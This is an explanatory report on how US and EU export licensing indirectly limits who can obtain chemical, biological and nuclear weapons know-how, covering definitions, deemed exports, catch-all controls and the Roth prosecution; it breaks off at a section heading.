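# Implicit export controls on weapons technology: how licensing limits who can obtain chemical, biological and nuclear know-how

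## What export licensing is and how it reaches weapons knowledge

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and private individuals to get a government's permission, called a licence, before passing certain goods, software or know-how to a foreign recipient. Know-how means the information and skill needed to develop, produce or use something. No single law sets out who may know how to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Export licensing partly controls who can obtain that knowledge, because much of it also has ordinary uses in medicine, industry and power generation, and companies trade in it.

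The US Commerce Department keeps a catalogue, the Commerce Control List, of goods, software and know-how with both civil and military uses. A finished, packaged medicine containing botulinum toxin falls under an entry that carries only anti-terrorism controls, as a rule in the Federal Register (2021) made explicit. A US company that sells the medicine therefore needs no licence to ship it to most of the world, though it does for a few destinations, including North Korea.

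But the company needs a licence before it teaches a foreign customer to make the toxin. The current list in the eCFR (the official online edition of US federal regulations) has a separate entry for "technology", the Commerce Department's legal term for know-how about the items it controls. *Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, exempts only customers in the countries of the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting states. For two other toxins it exempts no country, not even Canada or the United Kingdom.

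For plants that make listed precursor chemicals, the teaching that needs a BIS licence includes training personnel and consulting on specific problems. Teaching is presumably controlled more strictly than the product because a packaged medicine gets used up, while a customer who has learned to make its ingredient can keep making it and teach others. The pattern is not limited to toxins. Under BIS's *§ 742.14 Significant items*, a firm needs a licence to share know-how about the "hot section" of commercial jet engines with anyone outside Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

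### What a licence does

The exporter applies for the licence and is responsible for how it is used. BIS's *Part 750*, which governs the handling of applications, limits a licence to the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described, and makes it void from the start if the applicant lied or hid a material fact. A licence normally lasts four years. Licences for goods also limit quantity and value, but licences for technology do not, presumably because know-how cannot be counted in units.

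Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must decide it, go back to the applicant or send it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats a missing reply as no objection. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists the possible outcomes as approval, denial and return without action. The State Department chairs standing groups for the sensitive cases, one for nuclear exports and another, called the Shield, for chemical and biological ones. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, not counting some delays, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question or for a foreign government to give an assurance.

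BIS begins a refusal by sending a notice of intent to deny, which must give the legal basis and any change to the application that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. If the response doesn't change BIS's decision, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. An exporter who deliberately goes ahead without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, according to Global Sanctions, a reference site on trade restrictions.

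Licence conditions can narrow who receives a technology. When BIS lets a company release technology to a foreign firm, the licence ordinarily covers that firm's permanent and regular employees of other nationalities, but BIS can add a condition excluding people from particular countries. The licence holder must then pass the condition on in writing. This is about as close as the system comes to specifying who may learn something. Officials in other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes dropped conditions they had agreed on without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard licence terms.

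BIS approved 85% of the nearly 38,000 licence applications it processed in fiscal year 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These totals cover everything BIS licenses, including computer chips, so they are only a rough guide to how it treats weapons-related know-how. In a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators put the 2023 average at 38 days and cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit. A delay is not legally a refusal, but the customer cannot receive the know-how until the licence is granted.

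The timing of the decision matters more for know-how than for goods. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order a shipment back from sea, but it cannot take back a lesson already given. Most of its inspections also happen after export. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,786 post-shipment verifications and only 54 checks before licensing. It is much easier to visit a factory and confirm that a machine is still there than to confirm that an engineer has not repeated what she learned, so controlling know-how depends almost entirely on the judgement made beforehand.

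### Treaties, supplier groups and national law

Export licensing rests on promises that states have made to each other in treaties. Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise not to assist, encourage or induce any other state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention binds every party in similar terms, and covers help to states, groups of states and international organisations. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the broadest, since its parties may not help anyone to do what the convention forbids. All three promises cover know-how, because teaching is a form of assistance. None of the three articles lists controlled technology or sets out a procedure for licensing it.

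The nuclear and biological articles also deal with help to states and their organisations, and do little against terrorist groups or private smuggling networks. The UN Security Council addressed that gap in *Resolution 1540* (2004). The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every member state, whatever treaties that state has joined. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw such attempts. They must also maintain export controls, including controls on end users, with penalties for violations. The controls extend to "related materials", which the Council defined to include technology covered by the relevant treaties and "arrangements" or by national control lists. That arguably makes the supplier groups' lists a reference point even for states outside the groups.

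The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls, but the Council set no test for either word. The resolution calls on states to draw up control lists only "when necessary". A Council committee monitors how states carry it out. The committee's mandate now runs to 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The informal supplier groups provide much of the detail. Their members agree on common lists and guidelines, and each member then applies them through its own law.

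- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers items made for the nuclear fuel cycle, and other items of potential use in a nuclear weapons programme.
- The Australia Group covers items of potential use in chemical or biological weapons programmes.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers the means of delivering such weapons.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and most other goods and technology with both civil and military uses.

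Exporters deal directly only with national law, which four agencies administer in the United States. Commerce administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act; these cover military items and the related know-how, which the ITAR call "technical data". The Department of Energy authorises Americans to assist foreign nuclear power and fuel programmes, including by sharing unclassified know-how. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors, specialised nuclear equipment and nuclear material, so it mostly controls physical goods. Commerce's list excludes whatever another agency controls exclusively (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), so an exporter must first work out which agency's permission it needs.

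A country's treaty record affects what its engineers can learn from an American company. When BIS considers a nuclear-related export, it looks at whether the importing country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar agreement, whether international inspectors cover all its nuclear activities, and whether it has the kind of export controls that Resolution 1540 requires. Many of these items need no licence when exported to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

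The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, applies directly in all member states and contains a single control list drawn largely from the supplier groups' lists. It covers electronic transfers of software and technology as well as shipments. But an exporter applies for a licence to the authority of its own member state, and each state keeps its own controls on military goods. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that states also differ over when software counts as "specially designed" for a controlled item, so some control more than others despite the shared list.

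### Why the limit on knowledge is implicit

These rules regulate transfers of know-how, and so limit implicitly who can obtain it. They contain no register of people whom a government has approved to know how to produce a controlled toxin. The approved recipients are simply the people who may receive the know-how without a licence and those for whom someone has obtained one.

In the botulinum case, Americans at home and customers in Australia Group countries can obtain the know-how without a licence, but customers elsewhere need one. BIS has a policy of denying applications for Russia and Belarus, with narrow exceptions, and it generally refuses those for North Korea. Sharing the know-how with a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can also count as an export to that colleague's country (a "deemed export").

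BIS can change who may receive controlled technology without reviewing individual recipients. It once required a licence to export this technology to every destination. It then published a rule in the Federal Register that moved the entries for most listed pathogens and toxins, and for the related technology, from one column of its country chart to another. The Australia Group has 43 members, including the United States, and exports to the other members' countries no longer needed a licence. This allowed a large number of scientists and engineers there to receive the technology without one.

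The same structure leaves gaps. Someone who works out a method alone breaks no export rule, because no one has transferred anything to them. An American who learns it from another American in Ohio never comes to BIS's attention, whatever he intends. Other laws, separate from export control, cover some of these cases.

Secrecy classification restricts the information itself, at home as well as abroad, so even citizens need a clearance to read it. US nuclear weapons information is the extreme case, because most of it is classified by statute from the moment it exists. Most export-controlled know-how is unclassified, and a company's own engineers may discuss it every day. An exporter may need two separate permissions for information that is both classified and export-controlled.

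Sanctions target parties such as a government, a bank or a named person, and can cut them off from even ordinary trade. Export controls generally apply to particular items, whatever the destination, with lighter treatment for trusted destinations. The two overlap because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also lists foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled items without a licence.

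Criminal law bans some acts outright, such as building a nerve agent for a terrorist attack, and no licence can permit them. To convict, a prosecutor usually has to prove something about what the defendant knew or intended. A licensing officer does not have to prove knowledge or intent, and can refuse an application because the risk of diversion looks too high, even if the customer is honest. Export control can therefore act much earlier than criminal law, but it also stops some people who would have done no harm.

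AI models complicate export licensing because a model trained on enough science might explain things that a foreign customer would otherwise have to learn from a company's engineers. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the model's architecture can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them. Customers of a closed model usually have remote access, which means they send questions over a network and receive answers but never get a copy of the model. In January 2025, BIS created a control on the weights of the most advanced models, but it then announced that it would not enforce the rule and removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

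## What the law counts as know-how and as passing it on

An exporter needs a licence for know-how only if the information meets a legal definition and the planned act counts as an export. Much of the current US wording dates from 2016, when BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* set out new definitions of "technology", "required" and "foreign person".

### Technology, and the part of it that is "required"

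BIS's *Part 772* defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installing, maintaining or repairing it. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, conversation and whatever a visitor can work out by looking at a machine.

The main terms have their own definitions:

- "Development" covers every stage before serial production, from design research to prototypes and pilot production.
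- "Production" covers every stage of manufacture, including assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
- "Use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. If an entry on the Commerce Control List names only some of these, it covers only those.

When a company modifies an existing design, the law treats the result as a new item, so the company has to classify the know-how for the new version again.

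On its own, this definition would cover too much, because the information necessary to build a chemical reactor includes how to weld steel and read a drawing. The control list therefore contains a further rule, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page reproduces. BIS controls the technology "required" for a listed item, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

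BIS illustrates this with an imaginary product that is on the list if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer can reach at most 399 MHz with techniques A, B and C, and 400 MHz if it adds D and E. It needs all five techniques to make the listed product, but only D and E are "required", so only those two fall under the control. The manufacturer can therefore teach A, B and C to a foreign customer.

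Many entries contain no number like 400 MHz. For those, BIS looks at the characteristic or function named in the entry. In its example, an entry for aircraft specially designed for military use, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" is "required", however minor it is. The same reasoning presumably applies to an entry that simply names a toxin, so nearly every step specific to producing that toxin would be required, but general laboratory skills would not.

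The word "required" gives exporters a lot of freedom where the list sets a performance threshold, and probably much less where it names a substance. In both cases it leaves out general skills, which a weapons programme may need just as much. The narrow definition protects ordinary teaching and trade, but it also lets a foreign programme lawfully collect a good deal of useful background from suppliers who don't know its purpose.

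### Technical data under the arms rules

The State Department's matching term, "technical data", is broader. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines it as information required to design, develop, produce, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a "defence article", an item on the department's list of military goods. It also includes software directly related to defence articles, classified information about them, and information covered by a government order to keep an invention secret (an "invention secrecy order").

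This definition also uses the word "required", but without the EAR's limit to what is peculiarly responsible for a controlled characteristic, so officials have more room to treat an ordinary-looking manufacturing detail of a missile as technical data. The definition is limited mainly by its exclusions, which cover general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing information about an article's purpose, and general system descriptions.

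The ITAR also control help itself. According to Lexaris, a private site that reproduces the regulations, performing a "defence service" for a foreign person counts as exporting, whether the work takes place in the United States or abroad. For continuing help, a company asks the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement. If the foreign partner will also gain manufacturing rights or manufacturing know-how, the company needs a manufacturing licence agreement instead. Manufacturing know-how here means the detailed processes that turn a finished design into a working article.

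### Three documents about a chemical reactor

The Commerce Control List covers some chemical reactors, the vessels in which manufacturers carry out reactions, because a plant that makes pesticides or medicines could use the same vessel to make a chemical weapon. The entry identifies these reactors by their size and by the corrosion-resistant materials that touch the chemicals. Suppose an American company makes such a reactor, and three documents are on an engineer's desk.

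One is a textbook chapter on why some metals resist acids. BIS does not control it. The same principles apply to ships, pipes and unlisted vessels, so they are not peculiarly responsible for anything in the reactor's entry. The book is also on sale to anyone, and published information falls outside the EAR. BIS could control the chapter if the company's own engineers had written it and included an unpublished manufacturing process.

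A sales brochure might list a reactor's capacity, lining material and some suggested applications. A customer who reads it learns that the vessel resists corrosion, but not how to make one that does, so the brochure is not controlled. For a military product, the ITAR exclusion for basic marketing information would probably lead to the same result. But the title on the cover has no legal effect, and if the sales department added fabrication instructions, those would need the same treatment as any other manufacturing document.

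The remaining document, the production drawing, is controlled. It contains production technology, including the dimensions, materials and assembly details that the factory works from, and the parts that specify the vessel's corrosion-resistant interior are "required" for a listed item. A sheet that shows only the steel legs would not be controlled. Few companies would want to defend that distinction sheet by sheet, so they probably restrict the whole set.

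The law also distinguishes between drawings and the know-how behind them. BIS defines a category of "build-to-print" technology, which lets an already capable manufacturer make a product from drawings without further help. It excludes the design method, the engineering analysis and the detailed manufacturing know-how. A foreign factory with only the drawing might copy this reactor and still be unable to design a different one. Build-to-print information is still production technology, and an exporter has to check whether it needs a licence.

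### Export, release and deemed export

BIS's Part 734 defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Boston College's staff guide, *Key Definitions*, lists couriered parcels, items carried in luggage, emails, conversations, video sessions and downloads from the cloud as examples.

A "release" is an act that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person through an oral or written exchange or an inspection. An inspection counts only if it actually reveals the technology. A visitor who sees equipment while walking past its closed cabinet, for example, has probably learned nothing about how to make it.

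The law treats a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and calls it a "deemed export". The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* page gives the example of an American laboratory sharing infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in the United States, which the government may regulate as if the laboratory had sent the technology to China. The rule presumably exists because people take what they have learned with them when they go home.

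BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* do not count permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, even if they hold foreign passports. The rule does cover tourists, students, visiting scholars, sailors and diplomats. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore read the reactor drawing in Ohio without a licence, but a Brazilian on a work visa needs one. Immigration status is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to whether someone will pass the drawing on.

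The rules treat source code, which programmers write and read, differently from object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. Releasing controlled source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but transferring object code to the same person is not. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in Ohio run a controlled program in compiled form without a deemed-export licence, but it may need a licence to show her the source code. It may also need one to send the compiled program to her home country, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States.

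Object code is presumably excluded because someone who runs a program learns little about how it was written. But the exclusion does not necessarily cover everything the program displays. If the program displays a controlled drawing, the person looking at the drawing can still receive technology. The ITAR definition of a deemed export contains no similar exclusion for object code.

### Which country a person belongs to

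The two sets of US rules differ on which countries a release counts as an export to. Under the EAR, it is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

An engineer born in Iran might later become a Canadian citizen and work in the United States on a visa. If her employer shows her the reactor drawing, the law counts this as an export to Canada, and the employer needs no licence because Canada belongs to the Australia Group. If the employer shows her technical data about a military drone, the law counts this as an export to both Canada and Iran.

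The EAR test is simpler and more lenient towards people who emigrated long ago, but a recent passport may be a poor guide to where someone's ties lie. BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance partly deals with this by inviting employers to ask BIS when a person's status is uncertain, for example because of possible involvement in a nuclear or missile programme. BIS then looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. The ITAR test requires less judgement, but it can link a person for life to a country she left as a child.

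Both sets of rules still apply once the technology is abroad. If an American company sends its drawing to a firm in one country, and that firm shows it to an employee from another country, the firm has made a "deemed re-export" to the employee's country. The firm may need its own US licence, even though neither it nor the employee is American.

### The European Union's rules

Under the European Union's Regulation 2021/821, whether a transfer counts as an export depends much more on where the recipient is. A company exports technology when it sends it by email, telephone or other electronic means to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, or makes it available in electronic form to people outside that territory. Speech counts if someone describes the technology over the telephone or a similar medium.

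The EU rule is wider than the general US definition of an export on making technology available, which the US definition doesn't mention. BIS does apply that idea to controlled encryption software. Posting the software on a site that people abroad can reach counts as an export unless the owner takes adequate precautions.

But the EU has no general deemed-export rule. A German manufacturer needs no EU export licence to show its reactor drawing to a Brazilian engineer who lives and works in Munich. If she later emails the drawing to Brazil, that is an export, so she or her employer needs a licence.

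The EU rules on "technical assistance" cover some of the difference. SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement counts both technical data and technical assistance as forms of technology. The EU regulation has a separate article on assistance, which includes advice, training and passing on skills. A provider needs a licence if the assistance relates to listed items and the authorities have told the provider that those items may be for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or for certain military uses. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

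These rules also cover help given inside the EU to a resident of another country who is there temporarily. This is the closest EU equivalent to a deemed export, but it applies only when a weapons or military use is suspected, and it does not cover a foreign employee who has settled in the EU.

American employers therefore have to apply for permission for many employees who would never pass anything on. European employers avoid most of these applications, but their governments have to detect any later transfer, which is difficult if the engineer remembers the drawing and flies home.

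### One engineer at work

Under the US rules, an American engineer at the reactor company needs a licence to email the production drawing to a customer in São Paulo, because the email is an export and Brazil is not in the Australia Group. Emailing it to a customer in Hamburg would also be an export, but would not normally need a licence. Emailing it to an American colleague in the next office would not be an export.

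The next day she leads a tour of the laboratory for a group of Brazilian engineers. East Tennessee State University's *Deemed Exports* page lists laboratory tours among the situations that can involve a release. If the visitors see only the outside of finished vessels, she has probably released nothing. But if they watch the controlled stage of production closely enough to understand it, she has made a deemed export to Brazil. She can avoid this by covering the work or keeping that room off the tour.

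Then the São Paulo customer calls her with questions. She can explain anything in the published catalogue. If she explains how the factory produces the corrosion-resistant interior, she is exporting production technology, even if she never sends a document. Some maintenance advice may also count, depending on which elements of "use" the entry covers. She has to decide this while she talks, and there may be no record afterwards of what she said.

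SIPRI points out that intangible transfers are much less visible to the authorities than shipments. This makes enforcement difficult, and investigators have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

Later in the week the engineer hires a Brazilian postdoctoral researcher. Hiring her is not an export, and she can start with published work on corrosion, but the company needs a licence before she reads the production drawing. Training can also require a licence. SLAC's *Deemed Export* guidance, written for a national laboratory in California, counts hands-on instruction that involves "use" technology for controlled equipment as a release.

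For several kinds of work visa, the employer must also certify on the petition whether it needs an export licence for the technology the person will see. BIS took about two months to process an average application in 2025, so a postdoc could spend a sixth of a one-year contract waiting. The licence requirement ends if she becomes a permanent resident of the United States.

On Friday the engineer backs up her files to a server in Ireland. Under BIS's rules, the backup is not an export if it meets several conditions. The files must be unclassified and stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be at least as effective. Nobody may give the means of decryption to a third party, and the company must not intentionally store the files in a country under a US arms embargo. If the storage provider holds a key, the exemption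 does not apply and the company has to consider the ordinary rules. BIS has issued separate opinions on how those rules apply to cloud services.

The eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* has a similar exemption for technical data. It also requires that nobody send the files from an embargoed country.

Storing encrypted files is legal because nobody can read them without the password, so the law controls the password instead. If the engineer gives it to someone in Brazil, knowing that he will use it to open the drawing without the necessary licence, she needs the same permission as if she had sent him the drawing. She counts as knowing if she was aware of a high probability that he would do so, and BIS can infer that awareness if she deliberately avoided finding out. Under the ITAR, using a password to decrypt technical data outside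 the United States is a release, even if an American does it for her own use.

### United States v. Roth

The best-known prosecution under these rules involved a university professor and two of his students. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist who taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, was a minority owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company in Knoxville. According to *Government's Trial Brief*, by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, the company had two US Air Force contracts to design plasma actuators as flight controls for a small unmanned aircraft. These devices use electrically charged gas to change how air flows over a surface. The company subcontracted part of the work to Roth's laboratory.

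Roth gave two of his graduate research assistants, one from China and one from Iran, access to data from the project. A UMass Medical School presentation on the case describes the data as specific information from scientific tests on actuators intended for military drones. Roth also took project data to China, so the charges covered both a deemed export in Tennessee and an ordinary export by a traveller.

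He had at first tried to limit the sensitive research to an American graduate student, according to trial testimony reported by the Iran Times, but the separation did not last. The university's export control officer had also warned him about the project before he went to China.

Roth testified at his trial that he did not believe he had broken the law, because the research had not yet produced anything tangible. That argument fits badly with the definition of technical data, which covers information required for design and development, not just for a finished product. In 2008 a jury convicted him on all 18 counts of conspiracy, fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act. Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* described the case as the government's first use of that law against sharing data, rather than hardware, with foreigners at a university. The judge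 sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in January 2011. According to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011), the court found that the project's early-stage research data fell under the arms rules because the final objective was to put the actuators into military drones. The civil potential of plasma actuators did not help Roth. By this reasoning, a scientist has to consider a project's purpose as well as what the experiment measures.

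The Arms Export Control Act punishes only "wilful" violations. As Export Law Blog explains, the Sixth Circuit held that it was enough for Roth to know his conduct was unlawful. It rejected his argument that the prosecution also had to prove he knew the technology was on the US Munitions List. The court also held that the trial judge was entitled to refuse a separate jury instruction on ignorance of the law.

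Roth then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, relying on a 1987 decision in which the Eighth Circuit appeared to require that the defendant knew the item was listed, but the Court declined. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit decided another case under the same law, United States v. Bishop. McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014), a law firm's commentary, describes a standard like the Sixth Circuit's, under which an honest mistake about the list is no defence for someone who knows that the export is illegal.

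If prosecutors had to prove that an exporter knew what was on the Munitions List, as Roth argued, exporters could protect themselves by never reading it. His position still has some appeal, because the list is long and technical, and a physicist may honestly misread it. The Sixth Circuit's standard leaves a defence for someone who did not know that the conduct was illegal, but only against criminal charges. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

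Export Law Blog's *New Sentencing Hearing Scheduled for Professor Roth* reported that Roth later obtained a new sentencing hearing. He obtained it because the Supreme Court had narrowed a fraud law, unrelated to export control, under which the jury had also convicted him.

### Technology control plans

Roth tried informally to keep the sensitive work with one American student. Many employers now put such restrictions in a technology control plan, an internal document that sets out which information in a project is controlled, who may see it and how the employer will keep it from everyone else. Most of the measures are ordinary, such as locked rooms, restricted folders, visitor badges and separate meetings for the controlled part of a project. Staff usually receive a briefing and sign an agreement to follow the plan.

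The plan lets a foreign employee work on the uncontrolled part of a project by preventing the release of the controlled part. It cannot make an unlicensed release lawful. If the employer obtains a licence, the plan keeps the employee's access within the licence's terms. In the reactor company, the Brazilian postdoc might work on published corrosion data in an open laboratory while the production drawings stay in a folder she cannot open. Once BIS grants the licence, the company can give her access to the drawings it covers and keep the others closed.

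Employers cannot avoid the problem simply by hiring only US citizens. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons under either set of rules, and US law restricts discrimination against them based on citizenship.

BIS has written part of such a plan into the regulations for foreign companies that receive American technology. A company that may lawfully hold the technology can share it with permanent and regular employees from certain trusted countries without a further licence. It can do the same with employees from other countries if it has effective procedures against diversion and meets one of several further tests.

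The test that fits most private companies requires a non-disclosure agreement and a written "technology security or clearance plan". The company must also screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. These include regular travel to such a country, business relationships or a home there, or a salary from there. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of diversion, though nationality alone does not bar anyone. The company must keep its screening records for five years or for as long as the employee works there, whichever is longer, and show them to BIS on request.

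A thorough plan is in effect a list of which employees may see which controlled drawings, and it depends on the company to keep it accurate and enforce it. Even if a locked folder keeps the postdoc from opening a drawing, a colleague can still explain it to her in conversation.

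## How a licence decision turns on destination, end use and end user

An exporter who is about to pass on controlled technology still has to work out whether this particular customer may receive it without a licence. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* bases the answer on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. For a direct export from the United States, the procedure comes down to this order:

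1. Check that the item falls under the EAR. Published information does not, and neither do items that another agency exclusively controls.
2. Find the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, if it has one.
3. Note the reasons for control in that entry, and look up whether they require a licence for the destination country.
4. Check whether the US government restricts exports to the end user or to anyone else in the deal.
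5. Consider whether the end use is a prohibited one, such as a weapons programme.
6. If a licence is required, look for an exception. If none applies, apply for the licence or drop the deal.

The country, the end user or the end use alone can create a licence requirement. An export to a friendly country still needs a licence if the customer is on a restricted list, and an item on no control list can still need one because of what the customer plans to do with it.

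### Classification numbers and the country chart

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character code, its Export Control Classification Number. The first digit is the category, and Global Sanctions lists ten, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The letter gives the type of item, such as B for production and test equipment or E for technology. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, comes under 2B352 if it meets the criteria there, and the know-how for manufacturing such a fermenter comes under 2E002.

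Exporters classify their own items and remain responsible for any mistakes. They can also ask BIS, which must answer. Anything that falls under the EAR but matches no entry goes into a residual class, EAR99, which covers most ordinary commercial goods.

Each entry also gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks these up in the Commerce Country Chart, which lists countries down the side and reasons across the top. The export needs a licence if there is an X in the destination country's row under any of the item's reasons. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have separate, stricter rules.

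BIS also sorts countries into groups, which it uses to define exceptions and other rules. Group A:3 contains the Australia Group countries, D:4 contains countries of missile concern, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China.

Licence exceptions let an exporter skip the application if the deal meets set conditions. One exception, TSU, covers the basic instructions a customer needs to install and run lawfully bought equipment. An exporter who qualifies for several exceptions can choose any of them. But most exceptions only waive licence requirements based on the control list and country chart, and few apply when the customer or use is forbidden.

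### Catch-all controls

The list and the chart cover only items that officials thought to list. Catch-all controls require a licence for any item under the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will be used in certain weapons work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, dates these controls to the early 1990s and says they target widely available items that are still useful to a weapons programme. BIS also calls them EPCI controls, after the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which the George H. W. Bush administration announced in December 1990.

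The nuclear rule, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, applies to three kinds of work. The first is work on a nuclear explosive device, from research to testing and maintenance. The second is work on reactors, fuel plants and similar facilities that international inspectors do not cover. The third is work on certain sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, such as separating isotopes, processing used fuel and producing heavy water. This third category includes plants under full inspection, so the rule affects some peaceful projects. Exports to a list of trusted countries are exempt.

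For missiles, BIS's *Missile Technology* page also describes three triggers:

- rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, for use in or by a D:4 country
- any rocket or drone in a D:4 country if its characteristics or use are unknown
- any rocket or drone, anywhere, for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, exporters need a licence for anything they know will be used to make, store or maintain chemical or biological weapons in any country. They also need one for work on a whole plant to make listed precursor chemicals, unless the plant is in an Australia Group country. BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended the weapons rule to all countries. The nuclear rule exempts some countries, presumably because the Non-Proliferation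 Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, while the chemical and biological treaties allow no member to have the weapons. No licence exception applies to the chemical and biological controls, and BIS must refuse any export that would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon.

Catch-all controls cover some of the technology that the narrow definition of "required" leaves out. A company can normally teach unpublished general manufacturing techniques to anyone without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the pupil is building a weapon.

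### What an exporter "knows"

Catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows, and being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. The same test applies to sharing a password for encrypted files. BIS can infer this awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or from deliberate ignorance. The "high probability" test has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, and US anti-bribery law uses the same idea for payments made through middlemen.

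BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", circumstances that suggest an improper end use, end user or destination. Its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine training, and a delivery whose final destination is a freight forwarder. An exporter who sees no red flags can rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. She must ask about any she does see. If the answers explain the problem, she can go ahead. Otherwise, she should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

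A company cannot protect itself by avoiding information about how customers will use its product. BIS gives the example of a firm that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. BIS would usually treat such a policy as making any violation worse.

Several of the red flags concern packaging, shipping routes and delivery dates, which don't apply to technical help given over a video call. An exporter of know-how therefore has fewer clues and has to rely more on whether the request fits the customer's business.

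It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. Export Law Blog, discussing a case in which BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge, pointed out that the definition of knowledge does not specify when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. BIS warns in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, but also states that the guidance does not interpret the regulations. GW Thompson Law questioned another case, in which BIS relied on an outside tip-off without addressing whether the recipient had read it.

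In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition and replacing the words "high probability". It also proposed a safe harbour that would have protected exporters who followed the red-flag guidance, and the deletion of the disclaimer about interpreting the regulations. The disclaimer and the "high probability" test both remain, so an exporter can follow the guidance carefully without any guarantee that BIS will accept her judgement.

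### Help from Americans when no US item moves

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* covers Americans who work for a weapons programme using foreign equipment, which the rules above do not. A US person needs a licence to "support" chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives outside the exempt countries, or missiles in certain countries. Support includes performing any job, contract or service that the person knows may assist the programme, and moving foreign-made items between foreign countries. Financing, freight forwarding and negotiating all count.

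An American microbiologist who works abroad for a foreign employer, with foreign equipment and published papers, needs a licence if she knows that her work may help a biological weapons programme. BIS must refuse the licence if her help would make a material contribution to the programme. In its step-by-step guide, BIS tells US persons to check this licence requirement before they export even published information. CSET notes that the requirement applies even when everything the person uses is open source or the result of basic research.

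"US person" here includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, as CSET explains. A Brazilian researcher in Boston is therefore a US person when she advises someone else's weapons programme, even though she is a foreign person when her employer shows her a controlled drawing.

BIS requires this licence only where no other department, such as Energy or State, already controls the activity. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended these limits to cover support for foreign military intelligence in certain countries.

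### Restricted and pre-approved customers

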